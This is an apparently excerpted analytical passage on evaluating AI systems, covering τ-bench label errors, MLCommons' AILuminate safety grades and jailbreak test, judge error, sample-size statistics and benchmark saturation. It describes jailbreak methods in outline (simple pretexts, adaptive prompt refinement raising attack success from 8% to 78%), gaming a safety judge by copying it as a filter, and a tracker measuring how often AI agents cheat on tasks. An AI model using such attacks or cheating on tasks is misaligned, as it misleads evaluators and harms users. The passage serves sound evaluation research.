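The larger problem with τ-bench was its answer key. Rabanser and colleagues cite Cuadron and colleagues, who found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists several kinds of error. Some official answers contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that was ineligible for cancellation. Some requests were ambiguous, and others were impossible because they referred to dates in the past.

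An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 52%. The best score on Princeton's older leaderboard was 56%, so the apparent limit on the agents' ability may have come largely from the faulty tasks. If a model scored 70% on the original 50 tasks, as LLM Stats reports, it must have matched the official answer on at least nine faulty ones. Some of those matches may have been reasonable guesses about ambiguous requests, but in others the agent may have broken the airline's rules.

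The Princeton study therefore uses only the 26 sound tasks. Among the 13 agents for which the tracker compares the two versions, the best accuracy is 58.8% in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* and 83.1% on the sound tasks. Predictability also improved for almost every agent, because label errors no longer made justified confidence look excessive. Consistency and robustness did not reliably change. The cleaned test is fairer, but each of its 26 tasks accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

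## Graded safety testing of chatbots in AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots, released in December 2024 by MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities that grew out of a project to compare the speed of AI systems. Testers send each chatbot requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise improper content and collect 12,000 replies. Several language models then judge which replies violate a written standard, whereas the Princeton study of agents used one model to check the record of each run for broken rules. The share of violations determines the chatbot's grade, from Poor to Excellent.

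### Hazards, prompts and judges

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 hazards. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are non-violent crime, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings, so testers can leave them out when they don't apply.

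For most crimes, the standard allows a chatbot to give information about the crime but not to help someone commit it. For example, a chatbot may describe a bank robbery, or write a scene in which one robber urges another on, but it may not encourage the user to rob a bank.

AILuminate is meant to test a product as people use it, including any filters around the model. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed 15 systems at launch, including the same Mistral models with and without an output filter. A company that advertises its grade may not present the product as tested after changing the model's weights, standing instructions or safety features.

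Three contractors wrote most of the prompts. Two sets of 12,000 were drawn at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can use one set for practice. MLCommons has published a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the other set, the official one, secret so that developers can't train a model on the questions that decide its grade. Some prompts ask for harmful content directly, and others add a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. None imitate an expert who studies the chatbot's replies and changes approach.

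A group of language models judges the replies, because having people judge every reply would be slow and hard to repeat. MLCommons trained some of these models on replies that had each been labelled by three people, using the majority label. Using several models reduces the risk that a judge favours its own developer's products. MLCommons set the models to be strict, because it considers a missed violation worse than a false alarm. It does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who knew could build the same judges into a product as a filter and get a perfect score without making the product perfectly safe.

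### What each grade allows

Only the top grade has a fixed limit. The others depend on a ratio:

relative score = chatbot's share of violating replies / reference system's share.

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their two scores. At least two small open models therefore always earn Good or better when MLCommons sets the scale.

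The table's last column gives the limits from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. They imply that the reference system gave violating replies to about 15.4% of the prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's share | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share | 7.7% to 23.1% |
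| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's share | 46.3% or more |

On this scale, a chatbot graded Good may give a violating reply to more than one prompt in five. MLCommons describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the state of the art, so the grade shows how a chatbot compares with others, not whether the amount of harm is acceptable.

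Grades for single hazards can be even more lenient. In one system's report, MLCommons sets the range for Good on violent crime at 22.8% to 68.4%, which implies a reference score of 45.6%. A chatbot that gave a violating reply to every violent crime prompt would have 2.2 times the reference score and get a Fair, so no chatbot could get a Poor on this hazard.

At launch, according to Wired's *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*, Anthropic's Claude, Google's small Gemma model and Microsoft's Phi scored Very Good, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama scored Good. No system scored Excellent. Only OLMo scored Poor. MLCommons had included this research model to show that the test was hard enough to fail a model with little safety training. All these models are now several generations old.

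### The same chatbots under attack

A jailbreak is an input meant to get round a chatbot's safeguards. MLCommons built a companion test, still a draft, to measure how much worse chatbots do when users try this. It began with 1,200 of the published practice prompts, covering all 12 hazards, and recorded how 39 models replied. It then put the models through a fixed set of attacks and had the same judge assess both sets of replies. The main result is

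resilience gap = share of acceptable replies before − share of acceptable replies under attack.

In MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, 39 models scored an average of 19.8 percentage points lower under attack than without it. Of these, 29 dropped by one grade and six by two, and none scored above Good under attack. Five models that accept images as well as text lost an average of 25.3 points on a separate set of prompts.

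These averages are hard to apply to any particular product because MLCommons mostly tested open-weight models and didn't name them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* discusses the two tests together, noting that several leading models got good grades in normal use and that safety fell for every model tested under attack. A reader could easily conclude that the leading products lost about 20 points, but the anonymous results can't show that.

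The gap also depends on how well the model does on the baseline prompts. As with the relative corruption error on ImageNet-C, a model that already does badly has less room to get worse. The baseline prompts had been public, so developers may have trained some models to refuse them. This would improve the baseline results and widen the gap without making the model weaker under attack.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a chatbot

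Suppose testers have ten hostile versions of each request, and a chatbot resists all but one of them. It scores 90%, but someone who tries all ten versions of a request will always get a harmful reply. A determined user can also try attacks outside the set and learn from each refusal. Apart from errors by the judge, a score on fixed attacks is therefore at best an upper estimate of how well the chatbot would resist such a user. The same is true of the scores of image models under standard attacks on RobustBench.

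In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that improved its prompts step by step against a given model, and its success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks that worked on one model were often less effective on others, so a fixed set of prompts can also rank models wrongly if it happens to contain many attacks that work on one model and few that work on another. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that accurate measurement may require attacks that adapt to each model. They accept that an expert who adapted prompts to a chatbot would get a substantially higher share of harmful replies than AILuminate reports.

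Resistance to attack can also be scored by the cost of overcoming it. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and the most resistant cost over a hundred times as much to break as the least. A pass rate on fixed prompts would not show how much effort a further attack would need. Tests of single replies also do not reliably predict how models respond to attacks in longer conversations. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models both ways and found that attack success rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of them, with neither type of test consistently giving the higher rate.

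Fixed prompts are still useful in practice because they give every model the same test, which developers can repeat after each change. If a chatbot does badly on known attacks, its developers have specific failures to fix.

### Errors by the automatic judge

Ghosh and colleagues regard the judge as the largest source of error they have observed, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of replies. Their margin of error for a chatbot can span more than one grade. They argue that the judge's errors affect grades much less than they appear to, because the same judge also assesses the reference system and makes the same kinds of mistakes.

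Errors that affect both systems don't necessarily cancel in a ratio. Suppose a judge catches every violation but also flags 5% of acceptable replies. A reference system with a true violation rate of 5% will have a measured rate of 9.75% (5% plus 5% of the other 95%), and a chatbot with a true rate of 1% will have a measured rate of 5.95%. The true ratio is 0.2, which earns a Very Good, but the measured ratio is 0.61, which earns only a Good. False alarms move every chatbot towards the middle grade. A judge that wrongly flags more than one acceptable reply in 1,000 will also, on average, prevent even a perfectly safe chatbot from earning an Excellent.

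For the draft attack test, MLCommons reports that the judge passes 17.1% of violating replies and flags 29.7% of acceptable ones, and warns that such error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. If the second rate applied to every chatbot, one with no violations at all would have 29.7% of its replies flagged and be graded Fair. But three models were graded Very Good before the attacks, with at most 7.7% of their replies flagged, so the error rate must vary a great deal with the kind of reply. Plain refusals are presumably easy to judge, and the published rates may come from a harder mixture of replies.

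This matters for the resilience gap because attacks change the kind of reply a chatbot gives. Using the same judge for both halves of the test makes their results comparable only if the judge is about equally accurate on both. The gap will look too wide if the judge raises more false alarms on the odd replies that attacks produce, and too narrow if it misses more violations in them. In February 2026 MLCommons acknowledged that overall figures for a judge can hide systematic blind spots, and recommended checking its accuracy separately for each family of attacks. The secrecy around the main benchmark's judge makes it difficult for outsiders to do a similar check.

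### Moving references and a fixed list of hazards

ImageNet-C also scores models relative to a reference, but its reference, AlexNet, never changes, while AILuminate's is supposed to improve as small open models do. Ghosh and colleagues see this as an advantage because it raises the standard over time. It also means that a chatbot can drop from Good to Fair even if its replies get no worse, and that a Good from 2024 may represent a different share of violations than a Good from 2026. If MLCommons is slow to update the reference, new chatbots get good grades for beating old ones. MLCommons requires developers to label results from retired versions of the benchmark as obsolete, but a buyer who wants to know whether chatbots have become safer still needs the underlying percentages.

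A fixed list of hazards lets everyone test the same things but leaves other hazards out. Version 1.0 does not cover bias, and it tests only single replies, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation. The team wrote the standard in line with American norms and held no public consultation. The team also noted, in a list of ways the benchmark could fail, that it had not analysed how the test prompts differ from those that deployed chatbots receive.

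Under some of the rules, a category measures less than its name suggests. For specialised advice, judges look for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. A chatbot that gives dangerously wrong medical advice can pass if it also tells the user to see a doctor. One that correctly states when the polls open can fail for leaving out a warning or a link to an official source. The hazard grades also count a violating reply under the category of its prompt, so if a question about defamation leads a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the violation counts under defamation.

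The grade does not measure usefulness either, so a chatbot that refused every request would be graded Excellent if the judge were accurate. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a chatbot to selectively refuse the listed topics and can permanently ban those who do, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect violations.

### The developers' part in the test

The companies whose products receive grades also help run the test. The working group includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons and one of the paper's three chairs, is listed there under Google. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included in the first results.

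There are reasons to accept developers' role in designing the test. They know how chatbots fail, and they are more likely to use a test they helped to design. The working group is open to anyone, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix the problems found in an earlier version. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) adds that no tested model gets advance access to the official prompts or the judge. However, to test a model that runs on its developer's computers, MLCommons has to send the secret prompts there, which the team lists as a possible failure.

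None of this is evidence that anyone distorted a result. The developers' influence matters more in the benchmark's design, where choices that look technical can favour the industry. For instance, grading chatbots mainly against each other guarantees that some will look good, however many harmful replies they give.

### Languages and standards in 2026

The benchmark has grown more slowly than MLCommons planned. By June 2026, MLCommons offered public results for English and French but was still developing the Chinese and Hindi versions. The Chinese grades came from a preliminary version that used practice prompts. MLCommons had planned to fully release the attack test, with named models and a more accurate judge, in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed the test as a draft on its website.

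AILuminate's institutional position is stronger. MLCommons reports that two international standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. These citations don't oblige anyone to use AILuminate or reach a particular grade. MLCommons is also helping to write a further standard on what makes a good benchmark. In February 2026 it announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, that is meant to condense benchmark results into a risk label for buyers. Such a label would hide the margin of error even more than a grade does.

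### A consortium and a company as testers

A single company can write a test without negotiating the rules, as the security startup Gray Swan did for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). The tracker measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across 25 scenarios.

The number of scenarios limits what the ranking can show. If all 25 count equally, each makes up 4% of the score. The agent with the highest rate must then have cheated in at least 16 of them, so one odd scenario can't explain its result. But a single scenario in which one agent always cheats and another never does could produce a four-point gap between them. Rates this low also take many tests to measure precisely.

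A buyer can act on results for current, named models, but not on a table of anonymous ones. However, Gray Swan alone decided which scenarios to include and what counts as cheating, and as a firm that sells security, it has a commercial interest in finding risks. MLCommons grades chatbots by rules that many organisations negotiated, which makes its grades better suited to contracts and standards. Those rules may still be wrong, and some of the members who negotiated them had products to sell.

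The two testers also can't confirm each other's results, because an agent that never cheats may still give harmful replies. Outsiders could check AILuminate's results independently by having people re-grade a sample of the replies. Another team could check Gray Swan's tracker by writing new scenarios of the same kind and seeing whether the agents rank in the same order, as Recht and colleagues did with new photographs for ImageNet.

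## How many test items a comparison needs

RobustBench ranks image models on 10,000 photographs, while the Princeton study of agents used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The fewer items a test has, the more its scores depend on which items it includes. A benchmark's resolution is the smallest difference between systems that can be distinguished from chance using its results. Adding items improves resolution slowly, and much less if the new items resemble the old ones.

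### The margin of error on one score

If the *n* items in a test are a random sample from a large pool of similar items, and a system gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the system's accuracy on the whole pool. Ivanova and colleagues applied this formula to GSM-Symbolic.

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An agent that completes 80% of τ-bench's 26 corrected tasks in a single run has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/26), or 7.8 percentage points. The range therefore extends about 15 points either way, so the agent's true accuracy on tasks like these could be as low as 65% or as high as 95%.

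The table applies the formula to several benchmarks, assuming an accuracy of 80% on each. The last column shows how far apart two systems near 80% must score before chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, if their results are independent.

| Benchmark | Items | 95% margin on one score | Gap needed between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, corrected airline tasks | 26 | 15.4 points | 21.7 points |
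| GAIA, public questions | 165 | 6.1 points | 8.6 points |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| GSM8K, test questions | 1,319 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| AA-Omniscience, at release | 6,000 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. The formula covers only the error that comes from sampling items at random. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would give a margin of less than one percentage point, but extra prompts don't correct a judge's mistakes. The items also aren't always a random sample of what the benchmark's name suggests. SimpleQA's questions, for example, are deliberately hard.

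Developers often print the highest score in bold without checking whether its lead could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. Rabanser and colleagues put error bars on their results for agents, but each bar extends only one standard error, so readers need to roughly double it to get a 95% range.

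### Comparing two systems item by item

Two systems usually take the same test, and both tend to fail the hard items. Comparing them item by item removes much of the noise from this shared difficulty.

Suppose system A gets 90% of 1,000 items right and system B gets 88%. Their standard errors are 0.95 and 1.03 percentage points. If their results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.95² + 1.03²), or 1.4 points. A's two-point lead would then be 1.4 standard errors, less than the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

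Now suppose the item-by-item results show that the systems disagree on 6% of the items. A must be right on 40 of these 60 items and B on 20, because A has 20 more right answers in total. With *d* as the share of items on which they disagree and δ as the difference in accuracy,

paired standard error = √((*d* − δ²)/*n*) = √((0.06 − 0.02²)/1,000) = 0.77 points.

The same lead is now 2.6 standard errors, which is clearly significant. If the results had been independent, the systems would have disagreed on about 196 items, so the first calculation greatly overestimated the noise.

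Miller recommends the paired method wherever possible because it needs no extra test runs. It does need the result for every item, which a leaderboard that shows only total scores doesn't provide.

Even pairing helps little when a test has only 26 tasks. If two agents are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is like a coin toss. In single runs, one agent would have to win at least six such tasks (23% of the test) and lose none for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, since the chance of either agent winning all six is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%.

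An evaluator can calculate the necessary number of items in advance, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends while noting that precision has to be weighed against cost. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, the formula is

*n* = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on each item) / δ².

In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Systems A and B disagree on 6% of items, and detecting the two-point difference between them takes about 1,170 items. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a one-point difference would take about 4,700.

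Comparing many systems also makes false positives likely. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, about five pairs would still look significantly different at the 5% level.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

An agent's results vary because some tasks are harder than others and because the agent behaves differently from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates these two sources of variation. More runs per task reduce only the second. With *K* runs of each of *n* tasks, the standard error is

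√((variance between tasks + variance within tasks / *K*) / *n*).

For tasks that end in success or failure, the variance within tasks is (1 − C)/4, where C is the Princeton study's outcome consistency. An agent with an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 0.8 therefore has a variance of 0.05 within tasks and 0.11 between them. On 26 tasks, running each task five times instead of once would narrow the margin of error from 15.4 points to 13.3, and unlimited runs would only narrow it to 12.7. An evaluator who wrongly treated the five runs of each task as 130 independent results would report a margin of 6.9 points, about half the correct figure.

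Repeated runs can help more in a paired comparison, where much of the variation between tasks cancels out. In Miller's example of a 198-question test with very inconsistent models, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can increase the variance between questions. For example, a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions might be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 100%. Answers no longer vary from run to run, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

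### Related items count for less

Items can also overlap in what they test. Several questions may be about the same passage, or a benchmark may contain many versions of one problem. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several questions wrong.

Clustered standard errors allow for this by counting how strongly results within a group move together. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

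| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The error on DROP triples, so the 9,622 questions in DROP give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The correction hardly changes the error on RACE-H, so the size of the groups alone doesn't determine the effect.

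A standard formula from survey research gives the loss. If each group has *m* items and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic with a small maths model. When 100 questions came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. When they were ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Results on versions of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so by the formula the second set gave about as much information as 13 independent questions. The usual 95% interval, which ignores the grouping, contained the true score in 51% of draws.

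Grouping matters much less when the items in a group differ from one another. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation between tasks from the same project is typically only 0.03 to 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects still gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

Even a tiny correlation within groups of test items can matter when the groups are large. The 85,054 tumour images from the fifth hospital in WILDS come from ten slides, or about 8,500 per slide. If the correlation within a slide were only 0.01, the images would provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

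A test with very few groups contains too little information about how groups differ to estimate the correction from that test alone. When Qiu calculated 95% intervals for SWE-bench by resampling whole projects, the intervals based on two projects contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating the correlation from other systems' earlier results worked much better, and ten earlier submissions were enough to plan a test of a typical new submission.

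### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Whether the choice of items counts as a source of error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In their report for NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions).

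For the agent with 80% accuracy and a consistency of 0.8, five runs of the 26 tasks give a margin of about 4 points for benchmark accuracy and 13 for generalized accuracy. The smaller margin is right for a developer checking whether an update has changed performance on those tasks. An airline deciding whether to use the agent needs the larger one, because its customers will make other requests. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

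To get more information from the same results, Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models. These statistical models estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, much like the simple model Recht and colleagues offered for photographs.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. Its accuracy estimates were similar to ordinary averages, and its margins of error for generalized accuracy were narrower. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, so a badly chosen statistical model can make them misleading. But the method provides some ways to check those assumptions, and its estimates of each question's difficulty can help evaluators find faulty ones.

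It also separates inconsistency from differences in difficulty. Some models averaged about 83% on both a group of questions about simple tables and a group about whether arguments are logically valid. They answered any given table question more consistently than any given logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another.

### Small tests and perfect scores

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the theorem on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Such tests are common because good questions can be expensive. One set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

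The three researchers simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3 to 100 questions, so that they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also performed badly.

A shortfall of 2.5 points is modest, but the method fails completely when an agent completes all of the tasks or none of them. If an agent completes all 26, the calculated standard error is zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 87% to 100% in that case. For an agent that completes 21 of the 26, the Wilson interval runs from 62% to 91%, while the ordinary interval runs from 66% to 96%.

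Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with an initial assumption about how likely each accuracy is. They assume that all accuracies are equally likely. In their simulations of small tests with grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard errors were also too small, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals. They accept that the ordinary formulas work well with thousands of questions, so their objection is to using the approximation on smaller tests, and it doesn't weaken Miller's case for reporting uncertainty.

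### What a test without failures can show

Reliability often depends on failures that are too rare to appear in a normal test. If a system fails at a rate *r* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives a simple rule:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If an AI system passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If an agent completed all 26 airline tasks, its failure rate could still be as high as about 11%.

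A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. Even a system that fails once in 10,000 tests on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. If it fails once, the evaluator would need about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies similar reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A result with no failures is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but it hardly helps to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because the chance of such a result is 59% at 0.1% and 77% at 0.05%. Kaur concludes that fixed tests of a practical size can rule out common failures but not very rare ones.

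Comparing two rare failure rates is harder still. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which 2,000 runs of each model typically produced no failures. That puts both rates below about 0.15% but doesn't show whether additional training made failures rarer. The paper proposes altering the model so that failures become common, measuring the failure rate in the altered model, and estimating the original rate from the results.

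Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, instead search for the inputs that cause failures. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 0.001% to within about a tenth of its value would take about 10 million ordinary runs. On their GSM8K templates, failures were concentrated in certain inputs. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and then correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. When each answer was the majority of 16 attempts, two models that both answered over 99.9% of one template's questions correctly had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

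This works well for templates, where a program can list every possible input and its probability, but no such list exists for customers' requests. Clustered failures also weaken the 3/*n* rule, because results on 3,000 juggling questions that never use 2/7 are weak evidence of what happens when a user's question does.

### Errors over many steps

In a task with many steps, even a low error rate per step can be too high. If one error ruins the task, and errors occur independently at a rate *r* per step, the chance of completing *k* steps is (1 − *r*)ᵏ. An error rate of 0.1% gives about 90% success over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

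Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that an agent completes a 100-step task at least 99% of the time. The error rate per step must be no more than about 0.01%, and showing this takes about 30,000 single-step tests without a failure. Testing the complete task instead takes about 300 runs without a failure, which is also 30,000 steps. Under these assumptions, testing steps separately doesn't reduce the number of steps the company has to test.

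Testing complete tasks is usually more informative because real steps aren't independent. An agent may notice and correct an error, which makes the simple formula too pessimistic, or an early misunderstanding may affect everything that follows. However, each long task uses as much computing as many short ones and still counts as only one result.

### Weights that reverse a ranking

More test items can't settle a ranking that depends on how the evaluator combines several scores, as in Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score. The table shows two invented agents. In each of the last two columns, one dimension makes up half the total and the other two a quarter each.

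| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Half on consistency | Half on predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.82 | **0.83** | 0.79 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | **0.83** | 0.81 | **0.84** |

B ranks above A with equal weights, but A ranks above B once the weight on consistency is more than a third larger than the weight on predictability. Halving the penalty for wrong answers on AA-Omniscience would likewise put a different model first.

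NIST has piloted its own composite index, CoRIx, and plans further work on how to weight its parts and account for their measurement errors in the total score. Until an index does both, a buyer can learn more from the separate scores and their margins of error.

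## When a benchmark stops telling models apart

Adding test items helps only if the models differ by enough to detect. On tests such as GSM8K and GAIA, where the best scores are well above 90%, the leading models may be only a point apart. Developers usually then switch to a harder test, though some researchers think they abandon the old ones too early.

### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark is saturated only when the top models' scores are both too close to tell apart and near the highest achievable score, which can be below 100% because of label errors. thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, saturated at 94%.

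Scores can also bunch together far below the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this stagnation. One example is LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions so that models can't learn them in training. When Akhtar and colleagues collected its scores, the top five models were about one point apart, at around 79%.

A breakthrough in how models work can end stagnation on a benchmark. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which scores stayed close together until such a breakthrough.

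Some plateaus may be permanent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that a request often doesn't contain enough information to determine the right output. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

ceiling = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the request X, and I(X; Y) is the amount by which the request reduces it. Suppose there are eight equally likely answers (3 bits of uncertainty) and the request narrows them to two (1 bit). The ceiling is then 2/3, and even a perfect model can only guess between the last two.

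A model can get a perfect score on arithmetic, or on factual questions if it can look up whatever is missing, but not on requests for a good poem, because readers' tastes differ. Majumdar's comparison of top scores on several kinds of benchmark is consistent with this. Top scores were close to 100% on the highly saturated maths benchmarks but levelled off well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. Inconsistent grading of the writing would also produce this pattern.

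### An index of saturation for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure of saturation that anyone could calculate from a public leaderboard. They read 61 reports published by AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, searched for widely cited benchmark papers, and chose 60 text-only benchmarks, including GSM8K, SimpleQA and τ-bench. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, authorship and other properties.

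Their index compares the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*)

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so R is the gap between first and fifth place, measured in standard errors. If the top five tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap widens, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, one from 0.7 to 0.9 high, and one of 0.9 or more very high.

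In an ordinary standard error, *m* is the number of test items, *n*. Akhtar and colleagues use √*n* instead because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands. They argue that using *n* would give the largest tests very low indices simply because of their size.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The table shows how the index related to the properties that benchmark designers most often hope will limit saturation.

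| Property | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five | The trend was not statistically significant |
| Number of items | Larger tests had lower indices | The formula itself favours larger tests |
| Hidden test questions | No meaningful difference | Only four benchmarks were private |
| Expert authors | Less saturation than other benchmarks of similar age | Crowdsourced tests were older on average |
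| Several languages | Less saturation | These tests were 16 months younger on average |

Multiple-choice benchmarks and those where models wrote their own answers did not differ meaningfully in saturation either. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but this link was not significant after the researchers accounted for the benchmarks' age.

### What the labels depend on

Using √*n* instead of *n* as the sample size changes the index greatly. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the top five models score between 92% and 95%. The variance terms for the highest and lowest scores add up to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.121. With a sample size of √1,000, or about 32, the standard error is 6.2 points, R is 0.48, and the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points, R is 2.7, and the index is about 0.0006, which counts as very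 low saturation.

A gap of 2.7 standard errors is significant by the usual 1.96 rule, so the first and fifth models can be told apart even though the benchmark counts as highly saturated. Calculating the index with the full sample size causes the opposite problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the published index is 0.92. Using all 500 items would lower the index to about 0.14, which counts as "low" saturation, even though the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors and therefore not significant.

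When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √*n* to *n*, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label, though their ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of the benchmarks' relative saturation than of how many are saturated, a share that it puts at "nearly half" but that could have been very different.

The finding about size is partly circular because the formula for the index includes the number of items. If the hypothetical test above had 10,000 items and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.79 to 0.48. Larger tests do have better resolution, but the study can't show that they stay useful longer for any other reason.

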